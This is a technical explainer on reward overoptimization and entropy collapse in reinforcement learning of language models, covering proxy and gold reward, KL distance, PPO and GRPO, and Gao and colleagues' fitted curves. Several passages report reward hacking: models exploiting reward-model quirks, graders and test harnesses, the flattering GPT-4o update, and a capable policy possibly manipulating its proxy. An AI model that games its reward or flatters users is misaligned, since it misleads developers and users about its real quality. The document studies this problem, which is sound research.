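# Entropy collapse in long reinforcement learning runs and the far end of the proxy–gold reward curve

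## Proxy reward, gold reward, KL distance and policy entropy

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in the training of most current language models. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score is usually an imperfect measure of what the developers want. When training optimizes such a score strongly, the true quality of the responses tends to rise for a while and then fall, which researchers call overoptimization. The responses also usually become less varied during this training, until the model writes nearly the same response to a given prompt every time, which is called entropy collapse.

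Entropy collapse might stop true quality from falling further in a long run. If a model always writes the same response, training has nothing to compare, so the model might stop changing and keep whatever fault training had produced by then. Whether this happens depends on several quantities that are easy to confuse, especially three kinds of entropy.

### Prompt, response, reward, update

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. It produces a response by sampling one token after another, and the probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy, and the initial policy is the model before reinforcement learning.

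In each round of training, the policy produces several responses to each prompt in a batch, a scoring procedure assigns each response a reward, and an optimizer changes the model's weights to make responses with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. The next round samples from the updated policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the standard set-up is simpler than reinforcement learning for games or robots because the whole response counts as one action with one reward and has no effect on which prompt comes next. Runs that train models to reason can repeat the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times.

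In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second network, the reward model, which developers train on people's comparisons of pairs of responses to predict which response people prefer. This suits requests with no answer key, such as an explanation of opportunity cost, one of Lambert's examples. For mathematics and code, a program can compute the reward. If the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, the model puts its final answer in a box and a script compares it with 77. If the prompt asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the script runs unit tests.

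When there is no answer key, some methods sample many responses, treat the most common final answer as correct, and reward responses that match it. These methods reward a wrong answer whenever the policy gives it most often.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes. The gold reward measures the true quality that the proxy stands in for, and experimenters record it but do not train on it. For example, in a run that rewards answers for matching the majority vote, matching the majority is the proxy reward and matching the correct answer is the gold reward.

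Human judgement is an expensive gold standard, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced it with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. Next, they trained a policy against one of the smaller models alone and scored it with both that model (the proxy reward) and the large one (the gold reward). The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and later declined. Overoptimization is the stage of training after the gold reward peaks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up cannot measure any gap between the labels and what people want.

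An exploit is a kind of output that earns high proxy reward and low gold reward. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and rare tokens repeated because they trigger a quirk of the reward model. One exploit reached the public in April 2025, when an updated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. According to Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, the training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and offline benchmark results had looked good. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after releasing it.

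Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Under overoptimization, the proxy reward improves on new prompts too, but it is a flawed measure of the intended goal. Automatic checks are also proxies, though usually better ones. Lambert's book describes models as robust to overoptimization in mathematics and code, but Lambert's lecture mentions models that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

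### KL distance

The usual measure of how far training has moved a policy is its KL distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the current policy $\pi$ from the initial policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

To estimate the KL distance, one samples responses $y$ from the current policy, divides each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the initial policy, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the initial policy gave a certain response 1 per cent of the time and the trained policy always gives it, the KL distance on that prompt is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. KL distance is not strictly a distance, since swapping the two policies can change the value.

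Many plots use the square root, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is about 2.1 in this example. Gao and colleagues fitted gold reward as a function of $d$ because KL behaves like a squared distance. In their runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew at a roughly steady rate.

KL distance measures how much the distribution has changed, but some changes matter far more than others. Gao and colleagues warn that KL can increase without improving either reward, and that a very small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. The KL needed for a given improvement also depends on the method. Drawing 1,000 responses from the initial policy and keeping the one with the best proxy score gives a KL distance of ln 1000 − 999/1000, or about 5.9 nats. Reinforcement learning needs much more KL than this sampling method for gold reward to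 go through the same rise and fall.

### Token entropy, response entropy and answer entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a random choice is. A fair coin toss has ln 2, or 0.69 nats; a certain outcome has none.

Token entropy is the uncertainty of the next-token distribution. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines policy entropy as the average token entropy over sampled responses, and entropy collapse as a rapid fall in that average. Training logs usually report the same average. If the policy picks one token with 99 per cent probability and a single alternative with 1 per cent, the token entropy is 0.056 nats.

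Response entropy is the uncertainty over whole responses. It equals the average sum of the token entropies along a response, because the log probability of a response is the sum of its token log probabilities. Answer entropy is the uncertainty over the part of the response that the reward depends on, such as the final number in a mathematics problem.

Average token entropy, response entropy and answer entropy can differ widely. Suppose a reasoning model writes 5,000 tokens per response at an average of 0.05 nats per token. In a training log, the policy would look close to collapse. Yet the response entropy is 250 nats, equal to that of about 360 fair coin tosses, and two samples will almost never match word for word. The responses may still all end in the same final answer, in which case the answer entropy is zero. Conversely, if 4,999 of the tokens are certain and the remaining one is an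 even choice between two options that determines the answer, the average token entropy is only 0.00014 nats, but the two answers are equally likely.

Two policies with the same entropy can also have different KL distances from the initial policy. A policy that always gives the same response has zero entropy, whichever response it gives. Its KL distance is 4.6 nats if the initial policy gave that response 1 per cent of the time, and 13.8 nats if the initial policy gave it one time in a million.

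### What PPO and GRPO do with the rewards

Algorithms differ in how much one round of training can change the policy. Two common ones use the advantage, which is how much better a sampled response or token scored than the average for its prompt.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO so that training could take several optimization steps on one batch of samples without wrecking the policy. For each token, let $r$ be its probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the policy that produced the batch, and let $A$ be its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

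$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. Take a token that the old policy chose with probability 0.10. If its advantage is positive, training pushes the probability up until it passes 0.12, and from there the token contributes no gradient. If the advantage is negative, the downward push ends at 0.08. Clipping made a large difference in the original tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1: Schulman and colleagues report an average of 0.82 with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty.

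*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that clipping limits the incentive to move the policy further, not the probability ratio or the KL divergence itself. The limit also resets each round, when the updated policy becomes the old one. A token that begins at probability 0.001 and gains the full 20 per cent every round nears probability 1 in fewer than 40 rounds. Clipping therefore slows the growth of KL distance from the initial policy, as Gao and colleagues observe, but sets no final bound on it. Practitioners who want more randomness can raise only the upper clipping limit, known as clip-higher, or add an entropy bonus, a term in the objective that rewards randomness in the policy.

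PPO normally trains an extra network to predict the average reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which many reasoning runs use, drops that network and samples a group of responses to the same prompt instead. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. With eight responses, four right and four wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1. With seven right and one wrong, the right ones get +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. With eight right, every numerator is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, and the group then contributes nothing to the update. Such a set of equal rewards is a zero-variance group. Lambert describes the same condition from the side of the data: a problem that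 the model solves always or never yields no gradient.

The conditions for a tie depend on the source of the reward. When an automatic check scores the final answer, eight differently worded responses tie as soon as their answers agree, so answer entropy is the quantity to watch. A learned reward model will usually give eight different wordings slightly different scores, and dividing by the standard deviation makes even tiny differences count as much as large ones. With such a model, the signal is certain to disappear only when the responses themselves become identical.

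### The freeze hypothesis

The idea that entropy collapse puts a floor under gold reward consists of four claims, each leaning on the one before:

1. Entropy falls towards zero during training.
2. Low entropy shrinks the updates.
3. As the updates shrink, KL distance stops growing.
4. With KL distance constant, gold reward stays where it is.

A freeze is a hypothetical state in which entropy is so low that KL distance stops growing. Hao and colleagues provide some support for the link between entropy and updates. They argue that as responses become more similar, GRPO's advantages become less discriminative and training stagnates. They consider this harmful because they want the model to keep improving, but the same stagnation would give a policy past its gold reward peak some protection against further decline.

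Any of the claims can fail while the others hold. Entropy may level off well above zero, or token entropy may fall while the entropy of the answers does not. A policy with low token entropy can still produce responses that earn different rewards, and if one response in a group of eight earns a different reward from the other seven, its advantage is large in magnitude. Small updates can add up if they keep pointing in the same direction. Many different policies lie at the same KL distance from the initial one, and their gold rewards can differ, so a constant KL distance does not determine the policy or its gold reward.

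If all four claims hold, the level at which gold reward settles depends on when the policy freezes. A policy that freezes before gold reward peaks remains better than the initial one, while one that freezes long after the peak keeps exploiting the proxy reward.

### Gold reward against KL distance, and against training steps

Lambert notes that the same rise and fall appears whether the horizontal axis shows training steps or KL distance. The choice of axis hardly matters while the policy keeps moving steadily, since $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. It matters much more if the policy freezes, because the step count keeps rising while $d$ stops growing.

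If a policy reaches a KL distance of 100 nats at step 2,000 and then stops changing while training continues to step 10,000, a plot of gold reward against training steps is flat for the last 8,000 steps. A plot of gold reward against KL distance ends at 100 nats, with all the later checkpoints at that last point. The run gives no information about the curve's tail, the part beyond the largest measured KL distance. A fitted formula that predicts a further fall in gold reward at 200 nats could still be right.

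Gao and colleagues saw a similar effect with a different cause. In some runs they added a KL penalty, a term that lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the initial one. Under the stronger penalties, KL distance levelled off and gold reward settled earlier in training, but the relation between gold reward and KL distance did not change. They compare the effect to stopping the run early.

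A level stretch in the plot of gold reward against KL distance would instead mean that the policy was still moving while its gold reward stayed the same. That would count against any formula in which gold reward falls without limit.

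## What the fitted gold-reward curve predicts far beyond its data

In 2022, Gao and colleagues fitted their runs with a formula that gives gold reward as a function of $d$ alone. It matches their measurements well. At large $d$, it predicts that gold reward falls without limit, so the policy eventually becomes far worse than the model it started from. A real run would reach that point only if the formula held well past the data and $d$ kept growing.

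### The experiments and the two formulas

In most runs, Gao and colleagues used a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy that they had first fine-tuned on human demonstrations of instruction following. They trained the proxies on 90,000 of the 100,000 labelled comparisons and tested them on the rest. The response with the higher gold score was always labelled better, so the labels contained no random noise. They then shifted and scaled the scores so that the initial policy averages zero and the gold scores have a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

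They optimized against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses from the unchanged initial policy. The reinforcement learning (RL) runs used PPO, with no KL penalty except in one set of runs. The two methods needed different formulas:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further movement reduces the gain. In the RL runs, a single $\alpha$ fit every proxy size, while $\beta$ decreased smoothly as the proxy got larger.

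Gao and colleagues connect the coefficients to two ways in which a proxy can fail. If the proxy equals true quality plus well-behaved random noise, some of the optimization goes into selecting responses whose noise happens to raise their score. Gold reward then rises more slowly than proxy reward but never turns down, and they interpret $\alpha$ as reflecting this loss. They explain a downturn by the policy's responses drifting away from the kind of text the reward model trained on, until the features it relies on no longer track quality. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers so long that the extra length adds nothing. They attribute $\beta$ mostly to this drift, and in the 2022 version of the paper they write that in the limit of optimization it "results in an unbounded loss of utility".

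The curves are averages over many prompts, and the curve for a single prompt can look quite different. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, with the highest proxy score of the three and a gold score of 0.55.

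### The tail of the RL formula

Differentiating the RL formula gives the slope

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$$

which is zero at

$$d^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right)$$

This is the peak. Substituting $d^*$ back into the formula gives the peak gold reward, $R^* = \beta d^*$, and the slope simplifies to

$$R'(d) = -\beta \log\frac{d}{d^*}$$

Past the peak, gold reward falls at a rate that grows only logarithmically with $d$. It returns to its starting value when $\alpha = \beta \log d$, which happens at $d = e\,d^*$, or about 2.7 times the value of $d$ at the peak. Since KL distance is $d^2$, this point is at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the KL distance at the peak.

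In units of the peak, both coefficients drop out:

$$\frac{R}{R^*} = \frac{d}{d^*}\left(1 - \log\frac{d}{d^*}\right)$$

Every run that follows the formula therefore has the same tail, up to a choice of scale. The table below shows this tail, using a hypothetical run whose gold reward peaks at 25 nats ($d^* = 5$) as an example.

| $d/d^*$ | KL distance relative to the peak | KL distance in the illustrative run | $R/R^*$ |
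|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25 nats | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 nats | 0.61 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 185 nats | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 400 nats | −1.55 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,500 nats | −13.0 |

The policy in the example still has most of its peak gain at 100 nats, but at 400 nats it is worse than the initial policy by one and a half times that peak gain.

The same tail looks different on a plot with KL distance itself on the horizontal axis. The loss per extra nat is greatest at 185 nats, exactly where gold reward crosses its starting value, then gradually falls to about 60 per cent of that maximum at 2,500 nats. The formula has no plateau, because the loss per nat shrinks too slowly for the total loss to converge, but the bend in the plot could easily be mistaken for the approach to one.

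The formula for best-of-n sampling has a much steeper tail. It gives $R/R^* = x(2 - x)$ with $x = d/d^*$, so gold reward returns to its starting value at $2d^*$, and at $4d^*$ it is −8 times its peak value. Few people could sample that far, because KL distance grows only with the logarithm of $n$. If the peak were at 4 nats, or about 150 samples per prompt, returning to the starting value would take 24 million samples, and reaching $4d^*$ would take more than $10^{28}$. An RL run doesn't have this limit, since each update starts from the policy the previous one produced.

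With $\alpha$ fixed, the position of the peak is very sensitive to $\beta$. In the illustrative run, $\beta = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.522$ would put the peak at 25 nats, with a gold reward of 1. If a better reward model lowered $\beta$ by a quarter, to 0.15, the peak would move to 142 nats and its height would rise to 1.8. With a stronger proxy, gold reward can therefore still be rising at a KL distance far past the weaker proxy's peak.

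The formula also assumes that the proxy never changes. Developers can instead collect fresh labels and train a new reward model several times during a run. If each of $k$ rounds covers a distance $d/k$ with the same coefficients, and the distances add up, Gao and colleagues obtain

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

This puts the peak $k$ times as far out and makes it $k$ times as high. According to the paper, this scaling can hold only up to some number of rounds, because the formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$ and so must be wrong for very short distances.

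### How far the data reach

The best evidence that the formula extrapolates comes from best-of-n sampling. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new results well, but in terms of $d$ they reached only 30 per cent further than the old data.

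For RL they fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the low-KL part of each curve and compared the extrapolation with the rest. This is a reasonable test of whether the coefficients carry over to larger distances, but a weaker test of the formula, which they had chosen by experimenting with the full set of curves. They also report visually similar results in a second setting, WebGPT, in which a model answers questions using web pages.

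One rejected formula replaces $\log d$ with $\log(1 + d)$, which removes the infinite slope at the origin but extrapolated substantially worse. Another, the power law $d(\alpha - \beta d^{\gamma})$, needs a third parameter, and its best fits had a small $\gamma$, where it is almost the same as the logarithmic formula. All three formulas fall without limit at large $d$ and have no parameter for a floor, so fitting them could never have produced one. Even if gold reward had been about to level off just beyond the last checkpoint, the fitted curve would still have continued downwards. The absence of a floor is therefore mostly due to the choice of formulas, and the data provide little evidence about whether one exists.

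The same paper gives another reason for doubt. Gao and colleagues also fitted these formulas to the proxy reward, and when they extrapolated to higher KL distances, the predictions were systematically too low. Proxy reward kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$, while the fitted curves bent below it. The gold-reward fits did better, but a curve from this family can evidently fit the available data and still bend down too much beyond it.

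The true tail could also be worse than the fitted one for two reasons that don't concern entropy. First, the gold model and the proxies share an architecture, and their errors are probably correlated. Gao and colleagues write in the 2023 conference version that the set-up can therefore give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Second, in the 2022 version, they advise caution about extrapolation because a sufficiently capable policy might actively manipulate the proxy, and the fitted relationship might then break down. The models in these experiments were too weak to manipulate the proxy in this way.

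### Later fits

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) applied the RL formula to direct alignment algorithms, which do not use RL. They train the policy on a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or sampling from the policy during training. The experiments covered three such algorithms (DPO, IPO and SLiC), three model sizes from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, and seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy near its starting point. The task was to summarize Reddit posts. Instead of gold reward, the paper used the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 judged the model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

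The win rate rose and fell with KL distance much as gold reward had. Under the looser constraints, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The RL formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance, but Rafailov and colleagues found that a quadratic in $d$, the shape that best-of-n sampling had required, fitted about as well. If the two curves share a starting value and peak, then at $4d^*$ the RL formula gives −1.55 times the peak gain and the quadratic in $d$ gives −8 times. Data that both curves fit about equally well therefore give little guidance about what happens that far out. Both curves must also fail eventually in this setting, since a win rate cannot fall below zero.

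The decline in these runs may also have a different cause. Rafailov and colleagues argue that too many different policies can minimize the training objective. Suppose the data contain two judgements, one that response A is better than B and one that B is better than A. A policy that gives each response half the time minimizes the DPO loss, but so does a policy that always gives a third response absent from the data. If the same formula fits both this kind of failure and the exploitation of a reward model, a good fit is weak evidence about what shapes the tail of the curve.

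Direct alignment is also a limited test of the freeze hypothesis. Its training pairs are fixed, so these algorithms keep their signal even when the policy's own responses become identical. A continued decline under direct alignment would therefore not show that PPO or GRPO could keep changing the policy at low entropy.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) presents a more recent fit, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. In its law, the amount of preference data caps performance, so the curve levels off. Its experiments use best-of-n sampling and policy tilting, which shifts the initial policy's probabilities towards responses with high proxy reward, so they do not extend the RL curve to larger KL distances.

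### From KL distance to training steps

The RL formula doesn't include training steps, so forecasting a long run also requires knowing how $d$ changes with time. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, $d$ grew at a roughly steady rate.

We would expect KL distance to grow quadratically while the policy is moving steadily, because it is approximately quadratic in small changes to the weights. If successive updates all point in much the same direction, the total change is proportional to the number of steps, so KL distance grows as the square of the number of steps. If the updates pointed in random directions, they would partly cancel, and KL distance would grow only in proportion to the number of steps. The approximation holds only for small changes, so growth may not stay quadratic over a long run.

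With $d$ proportional to the step count $t$, the tail formula carries over directly:

$$\frac{R}{R^*} = \frac{t}{t^*}\left(1 - \log\frac{t}{t^*}\right)$$

A run whose gold reward peaks at step 1,000 would return to its starting quality by about step 2,700, and by step 4,000 its gold reward would be −1.55 times the peak. People who forecast that more training will make an overoptimized model ever worse usually rely on a similar extrapolation, often without mentioning the assumption about $d$.

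The chain rule separates the two ingredients:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = -\beta \log\frac{d}{d^*} \times \frac{dd}{dt}$$

The first factor comes from the fitted curve, and the second is the speed at which the policy moves away from the initial policy. If entropy collapse brought that speed to zero, gold reward would stop falling even though the first factor was still negative and the formula still correct. A policy that stopped at $2d^*$ would keep 61 per cent of its peak gain for the rest of training, while the gold reward of one that stopped at $4d^*$ would remain far below that of the initial policy.

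Slower growth in $d$ would delay the fall in gold reward but not stop it. If $d$ grew with the square root of the step count after the first update, gold reward would return to its starting value at 7.4 times the peak's step count, instead of 2.7 times, and then keep falling. Even logarithmic growth has no upper limit, and the formula produces a plateau in time only if $d$ approaches a finite value.

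Gao and colleagues' runs provide some evidence that KL distance can grow at a different speed without changing the gold-reward curve. The 6-billion-parameter policy reached its gold-reward peak at almost the same KL distance as the 1.2-billion-parameter policy, but its KL distance grew more slowly per step. The runs with a KL penalty fit the same pattern.

Still, the two factors may not be fully independent. Best-of-n sampling and RL produce different curves from the same proxies, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL distance to compare the amount of optimization between methods. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead. Evidently, the way a policy reaches a given KL distance affects its gold reward. A policy with almost no entropy might move differently from the same policy early in training, and then the coefficients, or the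 formula itself, could change as well.

### Entropy as the horizontal axis

Gao and colleagues used KL distance for the horizontal axis mostly because earlier work had done so, according to a reply on their behalf in the LessWrong discussion of the paper. According to the same reply, KL distance also limits how much the policy's outputs can change.

A reader of the Alignment Forum post in which leogao announced the paper asked how much RL reduces the entropy of the output, and whether the plot would look similar with entropy on the horizontal axis. The person who replied, apparently one of the paper's authors, had no data on hand. From experience, they expected entropy to fall roughly linearly over training, sometimes a little faster near the start, and to fluctuate more than KL distance does. They therefore expected the plot to look somewhat similar but noisier, and the formula to fit less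 well.

This is an informal recollection, and it is unclear whether the entropy is per token or per response. If it is accurate, entropy and $d$ both change at a roughly steady rate, so either could be used to track the run's progress within the measured range. Entropy cannot keep falling at that rate because it cannot go below zero, whereas the formula sets no such limit on $d$.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that average token entropy starts at 1.0 nat and falls to 0.6 by $d = 10$. A straight line through these values reaches zero at $d = 25$, or 625 nats. If gold reward peaked at $d^* = 5$, as in the earlier example, the formula gives a gold reward of about −3 times the peak value at $d = 25$. If the policy froze there, all of the gain would already be lost, though freezing would prevent further losses.

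The recollection does not determine what happens as the line approaches zero. For example, $d$ could keep growing at almost zero entropy if the policy shifts from one nearly certain response to another that was less likely under the initial policy.

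## Why policy entropy falls during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually lowers a policy's entropy because high-reward responses tend to be ones that were already likely under the policy. Rewarding an unlikely response raises entropy at first. A short calculation shows when each happens, and what a training log should look like when a policy starts using a new exploit.

### The change in entropy from one update

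At each position in a response, a language model computes a number called a logit for every possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits $z_a$ into probabilities:

$$\pi_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

The entropy of this distribution is $H = -\sum_a \pi_a \log \pi_a$. Raising one logit slightly, with the others fixed, changes entropy at the rate

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a} = -\pi_a\,(\log \pi_a + H)$$

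An update changes many logits at once. If the changes $\Delta z_a$ are small, their effects add up:

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi_a\,(\log \pi_a + H)\,\Delta z_a = -\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi_a,\ \Delta z_a\big)$$

The average of $\log \pi_a$ under the policy is $-H$, so the bracket is each token's log-probability minus that average, and the sum is therefore a covariance.

The logit changes depend on the algorithm. A plain policy-gradient step moves the logits in the direction that raises average reward fastest, which gives $\Delta z_a = \eta\,\pi_a A_a$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A_a$ is the token's advantage. Substituting this gives the result that Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, building on a derivation by Jiacai Liu:

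$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi_a,\ \pi_a A_a\big)$$

Entropy falls when the update mostly makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely tokens less likely, and it rises when the update does the reverse.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose a policy chooses between three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.80 nats. One token gets a reward of 1 and the other two get 0.

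If the reward goes to the 0.7 token, the average reward is 0.7 and the advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. Multiplying each by its token's probability gives 0.21, −0.14 and −0.07. With a learning rate of 1, far larger than in practice, these are also the changes in the logits. The 0.7 token becomes more likely, the other two become less likely, and entropy falls by about 0.10 nats.

If the token with probability 0.1 gets the reward instead, the advantages are −0.1, −0.1 and 0.9, and the logits change by −0.07, −0.02 and 0.09. Probability moves from the most likely token to the least likely one, and entropy rises by about 0.03 nats.

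| Rewarded token | Changes in the three logits | Entropy change from the formula | Exact entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +0.21, −0.14, −0.07 | −0.099 | −0.102 |
| 0.2 | −0.14, +0.16, −0.02 | +0.066 | +0.062 |
| 0.1 | −0.07, −0.02, +0.09 | +0.032 | +0.032 |

The derivative above shows that raising a single token's logit lowers entropy only if the token's probability is above $e^{-H}$, which is 0.45 here. This threshold separates likely tokens from rare ones, and it depends on the context. A token with probability 0.3 is rare if a single alternative has the other 0.7, but likely if dozens of alternatives share it.

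Hao and colleagues sort token updates into four cases: rewarding a likely token or penalizing a rare one lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare token or penalizing a likely one raises it. Entropy collapses when the updates that lower it consistently outweigh those that raise it.

### The entropy signature of a new exploit

Suppose training keeps rewarding the token that starts with probability 0.1 until the policy almost always chooses it. For simplicity, assume the other two tokens stay in their original ratio of 7 to 2. Entropy rises from 0.80 nats to a maximum of 0.99 nats when the rewarded token's probability reaches 0.37. It then falls, returning to 0.80 nats at a probability of about 0.68 and reaching 0.06 nats at a probability of 0.99.

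As a policy adopts an initially rare exploit, its entropy should therefore rise and then fall. The rise should stand out most when entropy has already collapsed. Suppose one token has probability 0.99 and the exploit has 0.01. As the exploit replaces the first token, entropy at that position rises from 0.06 nats to 0.69, when the two are equally likely, and then falls again. If the exploit's probability grows by 20 per cent per round, the rise takes a little over 20 rounds, long enough to appear in a log.

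The signal can be hard to see. If the exploit depends on a single token in a long response, the switch barely changes average token entropy. Different prompts may also switch at different times, which spreads the rise over a long stretch of training. An exploit that affects most of the response, such as a new writing style, would be easier to spot. If the exploit were a particular final answer, the switch would show clearly in answer entropy.

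A rise in entropy is also not proof of an exploit, because entropy rises in the same way when the policy learns a correct but unusual method. Some exploits cause no rise, for example when the initial policy already tends to write long, confident answers and the reward model favours them. Entropy can then fall from the start. It usually does when the reward is agreement with the majority vote, since the rewarded answer is normally the one the policy already gives most often.

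### How closely real runs follow the formula

The derivation assumes that each context has its own separate logits. In a real network, all contexts share the same weights, so training on one prompt also changes the responses to others. Cui and colleagues therefore compared the formula with a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They treated each whole response as one action and computed the covariance within the group of responses to each prompt. The covariance and the entropy lost at each step followed very similar curves, starting large and shrinking later in training. The covariance stayed positive throughout, so entropy kept falling.

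The covariance was higher for easy prompts than for hard ones. This makes sense because the policy's most likely responses to an easy problem are usually correct, so the reward reinforces what the policy already favored. On a hard problem, a response's high probability is weak evidence that it is correct.

The covariance formula describes the overall fall in entropy reasonably well but is a poor guide to which tokens cause it. Hao and colleagues compared Cui and colleagues' covariance measure with the actual entropy change at each token in three models and found correlations between roughly zero and 0.08. They attribute the weak correlations to the assumption that entropy is the same across the prompts in a batch, which puts the threshold between likely and rare tokens in the wrong place. Their own estimate, which uses the entropy of each context, reached rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.72.

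Clipping also affects entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a case in which the first-order formula implies constant entropy, but measured entropy changed in a way that depended on clipping. The paper notes that the formula omits higher-order terms and assumes an unclipped objective. In the first ten steps of a GRPO run, Hao and colleagues found that clipping mostly affected low-probability tokens. The upper clipping limit therefore tends to block increases in the probability of rare, rewarded tokens, which would have raised entropy.

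In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added up the estimated entropy changes of all tokens at each training step. They call the balance between entropy-raising and entropy-lowering updates the entropy flow. In their GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the total was strongly negative for the first 50 steps and then approached zero. Average token entropy fell sharply from about 0.25 nats over the same 50 steps and was soon close to zero. This happened even when they made only one update per batch, so clipping cannot be the whole cause of the collapse.

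In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trace the fall in entropy to tokens with positive advantages. A positive advantage raises the sampled token's probability and lowers that of every other token. Since the sampled token is usually one that was already likely, this concentrates the distribution further. A negative advantage usually has the opposite effect, moving probability from a likely token to the alternatives.

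They tested this by dropping tokens from training according to the sign of their advantage. The final entropy was 0.015 nats without the negative-advantage tokens and 0.88 nats without the positive-advantage ones. Ordinary GRPO ended at 0.018 nats, close to the first run. The first two runs had almost the same average accuracy on the mathematics tests, at 42.3 and 42.7 per cent.

### What makes entropy fall faster

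The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* by He, Liu and colleagues (2025) describes experiments on how fast entropy collapses. Their starting models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and already wrote long chains of reasoning. Entropy fell faster when they made several updates from the same batch of responses, either by splitting the batch into smaller parts or by reusing it. The later updates are off-policy, because the weights have changed since the policy produced the responses.

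The sampling temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen during training, also had a large effect. At a temperature of 0.6, the sampling policy had low entropy immediately on mathematics problems and soon afterwards on code. At a temperature of 1, test accuracy was lower in the early steps but improved more by the end. Larger batches and larger groups of responses per prompt had only minor effects on entropy. Across these experiments, faster entropy collapse generally went with worse test performance.

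Jin and colleagues also found that off-policy updates speed up the collapse. The final entropy was 0.118 nats with one update per batch and 0.018 with four. The extra updates raised the reward on the training problems, but average test accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. The share of test problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 74.4 to 71.3 per cent.

Xu and colleagues, by contrast, saw almost the same collapse with one update per batch as with eight. They used the same base model and the same collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems as Jin and colleagues, so the disagreement probably comes from other settings, possibly the learning rate. In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues used a rate nearly three times as high with a single update per batch, which would offset part of the benefit of making fewer updates.

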